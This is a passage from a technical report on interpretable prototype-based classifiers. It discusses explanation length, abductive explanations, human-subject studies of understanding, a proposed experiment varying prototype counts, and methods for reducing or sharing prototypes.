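A reader can answer the same question just as briefly with a tree. The paths to two leaves labelled "raven" each split from the path to the crow at some test, and these tests explain why the input didn't reach those leaves. Nauta and Seifert suggest reading ProtoTree, a deep network that arranges its prototypes in a tree, in a similar way, starting from the correct class and working upwards to the decisive node.

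A reader can sometimes tell an input's class from its distance to a single prototype. If the input's distance to $w$ is less than half the distance between $w$ and $v$, the input is nearer to $w$ than to $v$. A builder can therefore print a safe radius under each prototype's picture, equal to half its distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Any input within that radius belongs to the prototype's class, so the reader needs no further comparisons.

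In the small example, A1 is 3 units from B1, so its safe radius is 1.5. The input (2, 2) is 1.41 units from A1, which is enough to prove that it belongs to class A. The input (2.4, 2) also belongs to class A, but it is 1.72 units from A1, so the reader has to compare it with B1 too.

The test will probably fail often on images, because the distance includes differences that don't affect the choice between two classes. For example, the input (1, −4) is 5 units from A1, well outside the safe radius. But all of that distance is in the second feature, where A1 and B1 are identical, so it brings the input no closer to changing class. With 784 pixels, many small differences like this can add up.

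Some comparisons also follow from others. With one feature, an input that is nearer to its own prototype than to the ones on either side is nearer to it than to all the rest, so two comparisons are enough, even among 2,000 prototypes. With two features, a prototype has fewer than six neighbours on average. But with three or more features, every prototype can border every other, so there may be no comparisons to leave out.

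### When a tree has long paths

A tree with 2,048 leaves has paths of 11 tests only if it is balanced. In the most unbalanced case, each test splits off a single leaf, so the longest path has 2,047 tests, slightly more than the number of comparisons in the prototype model.

The number of tests a reader typically has to follow in this tree depends on how the inputs are distributed over the leaves. If they are spread evenly, the average path has about 1,024 tests. If each test sends half of the inputs that reach it to a leaf, the average is about two. The depth gives only the worst case, so a builder should also report the average number of tests over real inputs.

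Tests on the same feature can often be combined. "Under 60" followed by "under 40" means "under 40", so 11 tests may amount to a much shorter rule. This matters if the reader has to remember the rule, because remembering 11 tests is harder than checking them one at a time on paper. Nemecek and colleagues cite research by Feldman suggesting that people can understand logical rules with a complexity of five to nine, depending on their ability. Complexity here is roughly the number of conditions in the shortest version of the rule.

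Nemecek and colleagues also remove empty leaves after training and merge neighbouring leaves that predict the same class. The resulting tree is often unbalanced, but it has less to read and loses no accuracy. The equivalent step in a prototype model is to delete prototypes that are never the best match for any input.

A short path can still mislead if its leaf predicts poorly. In one of their COMPAS trees, defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences reach a leaf that predicts they will reoffend, but only 60 per cent of such defendants in new data did. Two of the trees they compared on another dataset had similar overall accuracy, yet the least accurate leaf was right 57.1 per cent of the time in one and 86.5 per cent in the other. In a prototype model, counts like those Bien and Tibshirani print above each prototype help to reveal the same problem.

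### Why the nearest prototypes may not prove the decision

Many displays keep the local explanation short by showing only the few prototypes most similar to the input. With a winner-takes-all rule, the nearest prototype is enough if the reader accepts that no other is nearer. The prototypes shown may not be enough to explain a prediction made with a weighted rule, even if the reader accepts that they are the nearest, because many weaker matches can add up.

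In the penguin example from the section on decision rules, two images had the same best match, the royal beak at 8, but different classes, so the best match alone is not enough to establish either decision.

For image 1, showing the two best matches out of five is enough to prove the decision. The second-best match, the emperor neck patch, has a similarity of 3, and the display must also show that none of the remaining similarities is higher than 3. Even in the worst case for the royal penguin, it then beats the emperor by 95 to 81.

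For image 2, the reader needs to see four matches. The three best have similarities of 8, 7 and 6, so the royal crest's similarity could be as high as 6. Because the crest has a weight of 15, a similarity of 6 would give the royal penguin 170 points and the emperor 130. The network chose the emperor, but the reader can't confirm that choice until the display also shows that the crest's similarity is 2. A display that always showed the three best matches would be enough to confirm the decision for image 1 but not for image 2.

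### Explanations that guarantee the output

An *abductive explanation* is a set of facts about an input that is enough to guarantee the model's output. An *abductive latent explanation* applies this idea to deep prototype networks, using similarities or distances in the latent space as the facts, such as how well a prototype matches a patch of the image. The 2025 paper that introduced the method covered networks that use Euclidean distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended it to several other kinds of network and compared the sizes of the explanations.

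The simplest version works like the penguin example. It lists the best matches in order and, after each one, calculates the worst case for the prototypes not yet listed. It stops when no other class could win. The list's length therefore varies from image to image, whereas ProtoPNet originally showed a fixed number of matches.

Another version uses the geometry behind the safe radius. If a patch is 2 units from one prototype, and that prototype is 10 units from a second, the patch must be between 8 and 12 units from the second. Each known distance limits where the patch can be, and therefore how similar it can be to prototypes not on the list. Combining several distances gives tighter limits.

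PIPNet allows a different shortcut because each patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.7, the others share the remaining 0.3. An explanation can also start with the prototypes that have a weight for the predicted class, then add only enough others to rule out the remaining classes.

The table shows the average number of prototypes per explanation when Soria and colleagues listed the best matches in order. The Gaussian network is a version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype also has a spread.

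| Network | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CUB birds (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| Gaussian network | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| PIPNet | 135 | 131 | 18 |

Starting from the prototypes with a weight for the predicted class reduced PIPNet's average explanation length to 103 on the flowers and 30 on the pets. Most of these explanations are still far too long to read for each decision. Proving a ProtoPNet decision on the flowers took about a fifth of all the prototypes on average. Showing the ten best matches may help, but it usually would not prove the decision.

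Proof length varies widely between images. PIPNet's average of 18 on the birds has a standard deviation of 38, and ProtoPNet's average of 199 on the flowers has a standard deviation of 254. Some decisions evidently have short proofs, while others need hundreds of prototypes. A builder could show the full proof when it is short and tell the reader when it isn't.

Soria and colleagues prefer to compare networks by relative size, which is the length of an explanation as a share of the longest one possible. This can mislead about how much there is to read. One type of explanation for PIPNet on the flowers had a relative size of only 0.2 per cent, the smallest for that dataset, but consisted of 250 pairs of patches and prototypes. The version with 103 prototypes had a relative size of 13.5 per cent, yet someone who has to read the explanation would choose that version.

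The geometric versions were usually longer still, partly because they need at least one fact about every patch of the image. For ProtoPNet on the flowers, they averaged 675 pairs with combined distances and 5,273 without. They can also be slow to compute. For ProtoPNet on the birds, combining distances averaged about 41 minutes per explanation.

All these results are for deep networks, so they don't show how long the proofs would be in a shallow one. The same geometry applies to a shallow network, with the whole input in place of a patch, so a proof could need only one distance, as it did for the input (2, 2). It would also be more useful to a reader, because its distances refer to things a person can see.

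Soria and colleagues tested the networks without first removing or merging any prototypes. They expect that doing so would shorten the explanations.

### How hard it is to find a short explanation

An explanation can also list input features instead of prototypes. For an image, it would list a set of pixels whose values guarantee the class, whatever the other pixels are. In the small example, any input with a first feature below 2.5 is in class A, so the explanation for (2, 2) needs only the first feature. The input (3, 4) is in class A only because its first feature is smaller than its second, so its explanation needs both.

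Soria and colleagues note that computing explanations over input features is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They give this as a reason for working with similarities instead, which they can do without an external solver.

That statement is about classifiers in general. For winner-takes-all models, the linear inequality makes part of the task easy. To check whether a set of pixels is enough for $w$ to beat $v$, the software gives every other pixel the value that most favours $v$, which is always black or white, and checks whether the inequality still holds. It repeats this for every rival. It can then start with all the pixels and try removing them one at a time, keeping a pixel only if the set is not enough without it. For 784 pixels and 1,998 rivals, this takes little computation.

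No pixel can be dropped from the resulting set without losing the proof that $w$ beats every rival. Dropping pixels in a different order may leave a smaller set, but finding the smallest is much harder. Each pixel helps to rule out some rivals, and the set has to rule out all of them, so this is a covering problem of a kind known to be NP-hard.

Building a decision tree presents a similar difficulty. Following a path through the tree is easy, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that constructing an optimal tree is NP-hard, so the usual fast methods sometimes produce a worse tree than necessary. So a long explanation from either model may mean only that the software didn't find a shorter one.

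## How to test whether people still understand the model

Counting prototypes, weights and comparisons shows how much there is to read, but not whether readers understand the model. To find out, a builder has to show people the display, ask them questions about the model that have right answers, and count their mistakes.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested people's understanding with three tasks. People had to work out a system's response, check a suggested response, or decide whether changing the inputs would affect whether the suggested response was correct. Similar tasks work for prototype networks.

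### What to ask readers

The small model from the start of the report, with prototypes A1 at (1, 1), A2 at (1, 4) and B1 at (4, 1), illustrates the main kinds of question. In a simulation test, readers see the prototypes and the input (2, 2) and predict the class the model will give it (A). The researcher can also ask which prototype decided the class (A1) and what happens when the first feature rises from 2 to 2.6 (the class changes to B). If the model puts an example of B into class A, the explanation should help readers notice the error.

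Readers can do well on any of these tasks without understanding the model:

| Task | What a good score suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Readers can apply the decision rule | They recognise the object without using the model |
| Find the deciding part | They know what the decision depends on | The display puts that part first or draws a box around it |
| Foresee the effect of a change | They know roughly where the border between the classes runs | Most changes in the test have no effect, and they always answer "no change" |
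| Spot an error | They can tell when to distrust the model | They know the subject well enough to ignore the explanation |

People can read handwritten digits without any model, which is a serious problem for a test that asks them to predict a model's output. The 20-prototype GLVQ model is right about 80 per cent of the time on MNIST, so a reader who ignored the prototypes and just named each digit would predict its output about 80 per cent of the time. With the 4,000-prototype model, the same reader would be right about 97 per cent of the time, so the larger model would seem easier to understand only because it makes fewer mistakes. A researcher can prevent this by taking half the test images from the model's mistakes, so that someone who only names digits scores 50 per cent with either model.

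In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) dealt with recognition differently, by using photographs of bird species that most people can't tell apart and hiding the class names.

A test meant to find errors that only an expert would notice should let readers use what they know. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, trained a decision tree to imitate a more complex model of diabetes risk. In one branch, a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection lowered the predicted risk. A physician told them that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. The likely explanation was that these patients had seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. A student could have followed that branch perfectly without noticing anything odd.

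The right task also depends on what readers want to do. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that estimates house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the price, and so needs to foresee the effect of a change. An estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from their own, and so needs to spot an error.

Asking people whether they understand the model is no substitute for testing them. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 on average after doing the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores, and several wrote that they had expected to do better.

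Computed measures can't replace human participants either. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) provides software that calculates 22 measures for deep prototype networks. Such measures take little effort to run and repeat, and they can reveal faults before anyone recruits participants. But when Kim and colleagues checked three automatic measures of heatmaps, which colour the important regions of an image, they found almost no correlation with people's confidence in the predictions. Measures of prototypes may do better, but researchers would have to check them against people's responses in the same way.

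### Experiments on the size of trees and rules

Much of the evidence on how a model's size affects understanding comes from decision trees and rules. In 2000, Michael Pazzani wrote that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) quotes this remark and describes some later research. In 2016, for example, Piltaver and colleagues studied how a decision tree's structure affects the time people need to classify an example, explain a decision or validate the model. Time is worth recording in these tests because readers of a larger model may still answer correctly but take much longer.

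Bastani and colleagues found that a larger model can be easier to read than a smaller one. They compared a 31-node tree with a much shorter rule list, both imitating the diabetes model. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about each, including whether the model would classify otherwise healthy patients over 50 as high risk and which group of patients a programme to help smokers quit should target.

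The students did at least as well with the tree as with the rule list, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). On one question, they had to identify the parts of the model that mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. With the tree, 91 per cent answered correctly, compared with 65 per cent with the rule list.

The structure of the two models probably explains this. A rule list applies the first rule that fits, so a later rule only matters for patients who don't fit any earlier one. To relate the first rule to the sixth, a reader has to think about the four in between. A tree shows this dependence in its branches.

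The experiment had only one tree and one list for this task, so this result doesn't show that large trees are easier to read than small ones. The tree was a diagram and the list looked like program code, so the layout may have affected the result too. In a second comparison, the students answered questions about balancing a pole on a moving cart. They did about as well with a 15-node tree as with a smaller set of rules.

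Lage and colleagues varied the explanations in a more controlled way and found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated variables did, consistently across tasks and subjects. In classification-by-components, every component is a new concept that readers have to learn, while a component that appears in the reasoning matrices of several classes is more like a repeated variable. If the finding carries over, adding a component makes a model harder to read than reusing an existing one does. Nobody seems to have tested this on components, which readers can look at instead of learning from a definition.

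Longer explanations can also change how much people trust a system. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) cites 2015 research on software that supports doctors' decisions, which found that overly detailed explanations made people trust the software more but also rely on it too much. Short or missing explanations reduced both trust and over-reliance.

### Why the findings conflict

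Other research suggests that people sometimes prefer longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules in four subject areas. They found no preference for shorter rules, and in two areas people slightly preferred longer ones. In earlier research by Igor Kononenko, doctors rejected rules because they were too short.

These findings concern a different question from whether small models are easier to understand, although they seem to contradict that idea. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between comprehensible models and plausible ones. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more willing to accept it as an explanation. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but nobody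 would believe it.

A doctor who rejects a short rule may still understand it. The rule may leave out symptoms that the doctor would always consider, and adding them could make it more convincing even if it became harder to apply. Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could use the models, while Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rules people found convincing, so both results can be right.

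The same can happen with prototypes. A model with a single prototype for the digit seven is easy to apply, but a reader who knows that some people write sevens with a crossbar may not accept it. A second prototype would make the model more believable but slightly longer to read. A builder who only asks people which display they prefer could end up with a model that people like but can't use.

### Experiments with deep prototype networks

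The larger experiments with prototypes have used deep networks that match patches of photographs. Kim and colleagues tested four methods on nearly 1,000 people, with 50 in each study. Two were prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and the other two produced heatmaps.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw explanations for four classes and had to choose the correct class. They succeeded as little as 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

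The single-prediction task shows why researchers should score right and wrong predictions separately. With one kind of heatmap on the bird photographs, participants accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones, so the explanation hardly helped them tell the two apart.

Kim and colleagues had to shorten the prototype explanations a lot before people could use them. The ProtoPNet model had 1,669 prototypes for 200 species. They thought it unrealistic to have people review the evidence for every species, so participants saw it for only one or four, without the similarity scores and weights. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took almost 14 minutes on average, twice as long as the heatmap studies. ProtoTree had 511 nodes and paths of up to ten decisions, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the final version, participants were shown the earlier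 decisions and made only the last two themselves.

The participants' answers suggest that they understood ProtoPNet's general principle. They tended to choose the species whose prototypes looked most similar to the bird, rating these prototypes 2.9 out of 4 for similarity on average, compared with 2.0 or 2.1 for the species they rejected. But their ratings had no significant correlation with the network's similarity scores, so they often judged similarity differently from the network.

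In 2023, Omid Davoodi and colleagues criticised the *HIVE* studies for asking people to rate vague qualities on a scale and for hiding the similarity scores the network uses. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, they tested six prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Participants mostly chose between two items instead of rating them, and in some versions could also answer "both" or "none".

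When Davoodi and colleagues showed participants only the prototypes, the participants accepted between 52 and 95 per cent of them, depending on the network. But even for the best network, participants thought only 43 per cent of the prototypes resembled the part of the photograph the network had matched them with, compared with 40 per cent for ProtoPNet.

The last experiment tested the decision rule on five of the networks. Participants saw the ten best-matching prototypes for a photograph, the class number of each prototype, and its similarity as a percentage of the best match. They then guessed which class the network had chosen. The researchers used 607 such sets of prototypes.

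| Network | People guessed the network's class correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

ProtoPool did much worse because its prototypes can belong to several classes. The display listed three class numbers for each prototype, so the ten prototypes no longer pointed clearly to one class.

People correctly predicted ProtoPNet's class 96 per cent of the time, even though most of its matches didn't look alike to them. They could do this without looking at the photographs, by checking which class number appeared most often near the top of the list. The test therefore shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation when the software supplies the similarities. In the *HIVE* studies, participants had to judge the similarities by eye, which probably explains much of the difference between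 the two sets of results.

### How many prototypes a fair explanation has to include

Before testing people, Davoodi and colleagues checked whether ten prototypes were enough to represent the network. They kept only the prototypes that best matched each bird photograph and measured how often the reduced network made the same decision as the full one. With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet made most of the same decisions as their full versions. ProtoPool agreed with its full version only 12 per cent of the time, and 39 per cent even with 100 of its 202 prototypes.

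The researchers tested people only on photographs for which ten prototypes produced the same decision as the full model. This was fair to the participants, who could not have predicted a decision that depended on something they couldn't see. But ProtoPool's 48.8 per cent therefore comes from the decisions that were easiest to display, and people would probably do worse on the rest. A builder should report both people's score and the share of decisions the display reproduces, because a display that people can follow isn't much use if it represents only a few of the model's decisions.

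This check is less strict than the proofs in the previous section, because it ignores the other prototypes instead of showing that they couldn't change the result.

Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that a very small network can be hard to understand. TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the seven classes of cats and dogs with seven prototypes, but the prototypes looked very little like the parts of the photographs they matched. To classify a photograph correctly, a network only has to place it closer to the right prototype than to the others, so the two need not look alike. The same could happen in a shallow network if one prototype has to represent many different inputs.

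### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly test whether people accept the prototypes and matches. For each prototype, *Tell me why* (2025) took 50 random images where the prototype had contributed to the prediction and checked whether they showed the same thing. On average, 86 per cent of a prototype's images fitted one category, such as a bird's breast. *ProtoSSL* (2026) applies questions adapted from Davoodi and colleagues to electrocardiograms. Participants said whether a prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it was a convincing match for the patient's recording. *ProDG* (2026) had people rate how similar prototypes were to an image and choose which of two explanations suited the image better.

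These questions help find bad prototypes, but a reader might approve every prototype and still be unable to predict the model's behaviour.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Two groups of 25 people studied a program that drives a car in a racing game, one group with prototypes and the other with no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the program would fail but did not make them more confident overall. The second group showed how well people could predict failures without prototypes, so the researchers could tell whether the prototypes helped.

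### Whether people can handle only five to nine items

Designers sometimes limit an explanation to between five and nine items, but neither source of this range shows how many prototypes a person can look through. One is George Miller's estimate that people can hold seven items in working memory, give or take two. The other is Feldman's research on how complicated a logical rule people can understand, which Nemecek and colleagues use to judge decision trees.

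The experiments above don't support a limit on how much a display can contain. On each question about the 31-node tree, most students in Bastani and colleagues' study answered correctly. A balanced tree of that size has only four tests on each path, so readers rarely need to think about more than a few nodes at once. Davoodi and colleagues' participants saw ten prototypes at a time and could still predict the decisions of four of the five networks. The prototypes stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to memorise them.

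It is harder to tell why people struggled with ProtoTree in the *HIVE* pilot studies. The length of its paths could have overwhelmed them, since these had up to ten decisions, just above the supposed limit. But so could the size of the full tree, which had 511 nodes, or having to judge at each decision whether a prototype was present.

It is also unclear what counts as one item. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) point out in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that people recognise an image at once but have to read a table row value by value. A picture of a seven may therefore count as one item, while a profile of 32 steroids could count as 32. Grouping the steroids into a few meaningful classes would reduce that number.

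Karolczak and Stefanowski also claim that too many prototypes immediately exceed the working memory of a reader without technical training. They don't test this, but they call for experiments on how explanation size affects people's accuracy and speed, to find a counterpart to Miller's number for tables. Until someone runs these experiments, the range of five to nine is best treated as a warning about what readers have to remember. For example, someone reading a reasoning matrix without pictures has to remember what each component looks like. The number of columns matters less if the matrix includes the pictures.

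### A test that varies the number of prototypes

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people understand a shallow prototype network as the number of prototypes varies. The following design would test this for a winner-takes-all model.

The study could use handwritten characters from a script that the participants can't read, with ten classes labelled by numbers. This keeps the task visual but prevents people from relying on what they already know. The researchers would train models with 10, 40 and 160 prototypes and check that nearly all the prototypes are distinct and in use. Otherwise, the largest model might give participants no more to read than the middle one.

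Some participants would see all the prototypes while they answer, and others would study the model first and then answer from memory. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a suitable procedure, in which people view rounds of 5, 10 and 15 images with explanations and, after each round, predict the model's class for seven new images. If the limit of five to nine concerns memory, a larger model should reduce accuracy much more in the groups that answer from memory.

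Two further groups would see 40 ordinary training examples with their correct labels instead of prototypes. One group would predict the model's output with the examples in view, and the other would predict it from memory. If they do as well as people shown the 40-prototype model, then people learn nothing about the model from its prototypes that they couldn't learn from ordinary examples.

That makes eight groups. Each participant should see only one model or set of examples, as in the experiments that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes, because someone who has studied the small model would have an advantage with the large one. The tasks could be as follows:

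| Task | What participants do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Choose the model's class for 24 characters | Accuracy and time |
| Find the deciding part | Point to the prototype nearest to each character | Whether it is the model's nearest prototype |
| Foresee a change | Say whether adding or removing a stroke changes the class | Accuracy for changes that matter and changes that don't |
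| Spot an error | Judge ten decisions, half of them wrong, from the nearest prototypes | Accuracy for right and wrong decisions separately |
| Find a planted fault | Look through all the prototypes for one with the wrong label | Whether they find it, and how long it takes |

The tasks of finding the deciding prototype and finding the planted fault only make sense for people who can see the prototypes. Finding the planted fault is the best test of whether people can read the whole model, because the other tasks each concern a single decision.

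The 24 characters should be ones that all three models classify the same way, and half should be misclassified. The correct answers are then the same for every group, and only the amount to read differs. This requires a large collection of test images, because the 160-prototype model will probably make few mistakes. In a test of size, participants should be able to choose from all ten classes, because with fewer options they could skip the prototypes of the classes left out. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) offered only four classes, after a trial suggested that more would be quite difficult.

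The display should not show the distances during the prediction task, because people could then get a nearly perfect score with any model by finding the smallest number. Without the distances, they may overlook the nearest prototype because there are so many, or see it but think another looks more similar. Asking people to point to the nearest prototype helps to separate these two mistakes. If they choose the wrong prototype as often with 10 prototypes as with 160, the problem is the distance measure rather than the size of the model.

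Practice questions and a few very easy ones can identify people who aren't paying attention, but they must be the same for every group. Davoodi and colleagues admitted only people who answered all seven practice questions correctly. If the practice questions used the model under test, a rule this strict would remove more people from the 160-prototype groups and make that model seem easier to understand than it is. Researchers should also report how many people in each group gave up.

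The number of participants needed depends on how much individuals differ. In the *HIVE* studies with heatmaps, the standard deviation between participants was usually between 15 and 33 percentage points, but each score came from only five images, so a longer test should reduce it. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points between two groups. With 25 per group, the difference would have to be about 16 points for the same chance. Eight groups of 63, or 504 people, would cost about £3,200 before fees for half an hour each at £12.84 an hour, the rate paid in *Personalized Interpretability*.

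The results would apply only to the winner-takes-all rule. A similar test of classification-by-components would have to show people the reasoning matrices too. It should also vary the number of components separately from the number of non-zero weights, because a model can have few components but many non-zero weights for every class.

A hospital testing a diagnostic model can't recruit 504 specialists, but it can learn something from 12. If a confusing display misleads one specialist in three, there is a better than 99 per cent chance that it will mislead at least one of the 12. A test this small can show that a particular model needs a better display or fewer prototypes before anyone relies on it, but it can't measure how understanding declines as models grow.

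## Ways to get by with fewer prototypes

If a test shows that readers can't follow a model, the builder can try to make it smaller. A sensible first step is to remove prototypes that contribute little, because the rest of the model then works as before. Sharing prototypes between classes, or using each prototype for more, can reduce the number further but also changes what the reader has to understand.

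### Selecting a small set that covers each class

The method Bien and Tibshirani use to select prototypes, which covers each class with balls of a fixed radius, minimises the quantity

$$\sum_i \xi_i+\sum_i \eta_i+\lambda N,$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has no prototype of its own class within the radius and 0 otherwise, $\eta_i$ is the number of prototypes of other classes within the radius, $N$ is the number of prototypes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one.

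Suppose there is one measurement, class A has examples at 1, 2, 3 and 6, and class B has examples at 7, 8 and 9. The radius is 1.5 and the penalty per prototype is 1/7. A prototype for A at 2 covers three examples of A, and a prototype for B at 8 covers all of B. Only the example at 6 is left uncovered, and no example is near a prototype of the wrong class, so the total is 1 + 0 + 2/7, or about 1.29. Adding a prototype for A at 6 would cover that example but would also put a prototype of the wrong class near the B at 7, raising the total to 1.43. The best solution therefore has two prototypes and leaves the example at 6 uncovered, and the nearest-prototype rule will assign that example to B.

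The radius affects the length of the list more than the penalty does. With a radius below 1, no example covers any other, so all seven become prototypes. With a radius of 10, every ball contains all seven examples. A prototype for A then covers four examples correctly and three wrongly, so it is just worth adding. A prototype for B covers three correctly and four wrongly, so class B gets none. A builder who increases the radius to shorten the list should therefore check that every class still has a prototype.

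Finding the best set is NP-hard, so Bien and Tibshirani offer two approximate methods. The first allows prototypes to be selected fractionally, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then uses the fractions as probabilities for selecting whole prototypes. The second is the method described earlier, which adds the prototype with the largest improvement at each step. They prefer the second because it takes less computation, gives the same answer every time and puts the prototypes in order.

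This order lets readers stop at any point and still have seen the prototypes that cover the most images. It also shows how much they miss by stopping. For the postcode digits, each of the last 2,914 prototypes covered only itself, so the first 458 cover at most 4,377 of the 7,291 training images, or 60 per cent. The nearest-prototype rule may still classify many of the uncovered images correctly, but none of them has a close match among those 458 prototypes.

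A related method by Carey Priebe and colleagues gives each ball its own radius, so one large ball can fill a region that contains a single class. This can reduce the number of prototypes, but Bien and Tibshirani keep the radius fixed because such a region may contain a lot of variety that the reader ought to see. For example, if a single handwritten zero represented every zero in the region, the reader could learn little about the different ways people write them.

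Bien and Tibshirani tested their method as a shallow classifier, and it works with any measure of distance. A builder with 160 trained prototypes could use those as the candidates and let the method choose among them. The builder would then have to measure accuracy again, because removing a prototype moves the borders of its neighbours, and the quantity above doesn't account for that.

### Preventing duplicates

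Merging identical prototypes after training only reduces the number of pictures to inspect. If training produced distinct prototypes, the same number would cover more of the data, so a smaller model might be accurate enough.

Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, tried to do this through the structure of a deep network. They begin with a ProtoPNet in which six of a bird's ten prototypes showed nearly identical wing patterns. Their own network has ten attention heads, and each computes its own version of the image's features by combining information from different places in the image. Every class has ten prototypes, one for each head, and the network compares each prototype only with the output of its head.

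With this arrangement, no two prototypes of a class receive the same features. Two heads could still respond to the same part of the bird, such as a wing, so Lin and Wright add a training term that penalises a prototype for matching the other heads' outputs too well. They attribute the prototypes' diversity to the architecture, but they also found too little diversity when this term was very weak.

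They measured the results on the CUB bird photographs, which come with labels for 15 body parts. Their Coverage score is high if most prototypes match some body part and most body parts have a prototype. Their Diversity score is high if prototypes for the same part overlap little and the prototypes are spread evenly over the parts. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Network | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
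|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| One head per prototype | 81.6% | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| The same, trained to ignore the background | 81.7% | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Over half of the improvement in Diversity came from penalising matches on the background, which requires an outline of the bird in every training photograph. But Lin and Wright kept 2,000 prototypes in all three networks in the table, so each network takes the same amount of reading. Their results make it plausible that five different prototypes per class could replace ten repetitive ones, but they didn't train a smaller network to test this.

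A builder can apply the same principle to a shallow network, which has no attention heads, by giving each component its own part of the input. In the steroid test, one component could compare only one class of steroids and another a different class. For digits, each component could cover one area of the image. No two components could then be copies of each other, since they would receive different pixels. But a digit written slightly off-centre would have its strokes in the wrong areas.

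Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, avoid duplicates by assigning every patch of a class's training images to exactly one of the class's prototypes, with about the same number going to each. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its own patches. No prototype can go unused, and two are unlikely to coincide because they never average the same patches.

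They tested this in a deep network, but the procedure would work on whole images in a shallow one. The equal shares could be a problem there. Suppose 20 of 100 sevens have a crossbar and the class has two prototypes. Each prototype must represent 50 sevens, so even if all 20 with crossbars go to the same one, 30 without must join them. Their average has a crossbar at 40 per cent strength, which matches neither way of writing the digit. A builder who knows roughly how common each form is could set unequal shares.

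Zhu and colleagues measure repetition by drawing a fixed-size box around each prototype's best match in an image and calculating how much the boxes overlap. This method also suits shallow networks that use small patches. It can't measure repetition among whole-image prototypes, because every box would be the entire image, so the distance between prototypes is a better measure for them.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

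Many bird species have black wings, and a network with class-specific prototypes may learn a separate black-wing prototype for each one. ProtoPShare and ProtoPool, both deep networks based on ProtoPNet, let species share prototypes instead. According to *PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, ProtoPShare prunes a ProtoPNet to make its explanations smaller, while ProtoPool shares prototypes without pruning, but the builder must choose the number of prototypes in advance.

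Nauta and colleagues compared these networks with others on CUB. They also measured *purity*, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same part of a bird. A prototype with low purity might match a wing in one photograph and a beak in another.

| Network | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes for one prediction | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2% | 46% |
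| ProtoPShare | 400 | 400 | 74.7% | 43% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 85.5% | 36% |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8 | 82.2% | 14% |
| PIPNet with ResNet50 | 731 | 12 | 82.0% | 65% |
| PIPNet with ConvNeXt | 495 | 10 | 84.3% | 93% |

Going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points when Lin and Wright built both networks on the same deep network, compared with an apparent loss of 4.5 points otherwise. In their test, ProtoPShare also had much higher Coverage than ProtoPNet (0.59 compared with 0.44), so many of the prototypes it removed were probably repetitive.

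ProtoPool needs about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, but they are less pure. Nauta and colleagues found that existing networks with fewer prototypes tend to have less pure ones, and they connect this with the risk that a network with too few prototypes will use one for two unrelated things. Sharing prototypes doesn't necessarily make them less pure, since ProtoPShare's are almost as pure as ProtoPNet's. The number of prototypes doesn't fully explain the differences in purity, because ProtoTree has as many as ProtoPool but its prototypes are less than half as pure.

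Even a pure prototype is harder to read if several classes share it. A reader who knows that a prototype belongs only to the cardinal can look for something typical of cardinals, but when ten species share it, the reader has to work out what all ten have in common. This probably contributed to ProtoPool's poor results in the experiment where people guessed a network's decision from its ten best matches.

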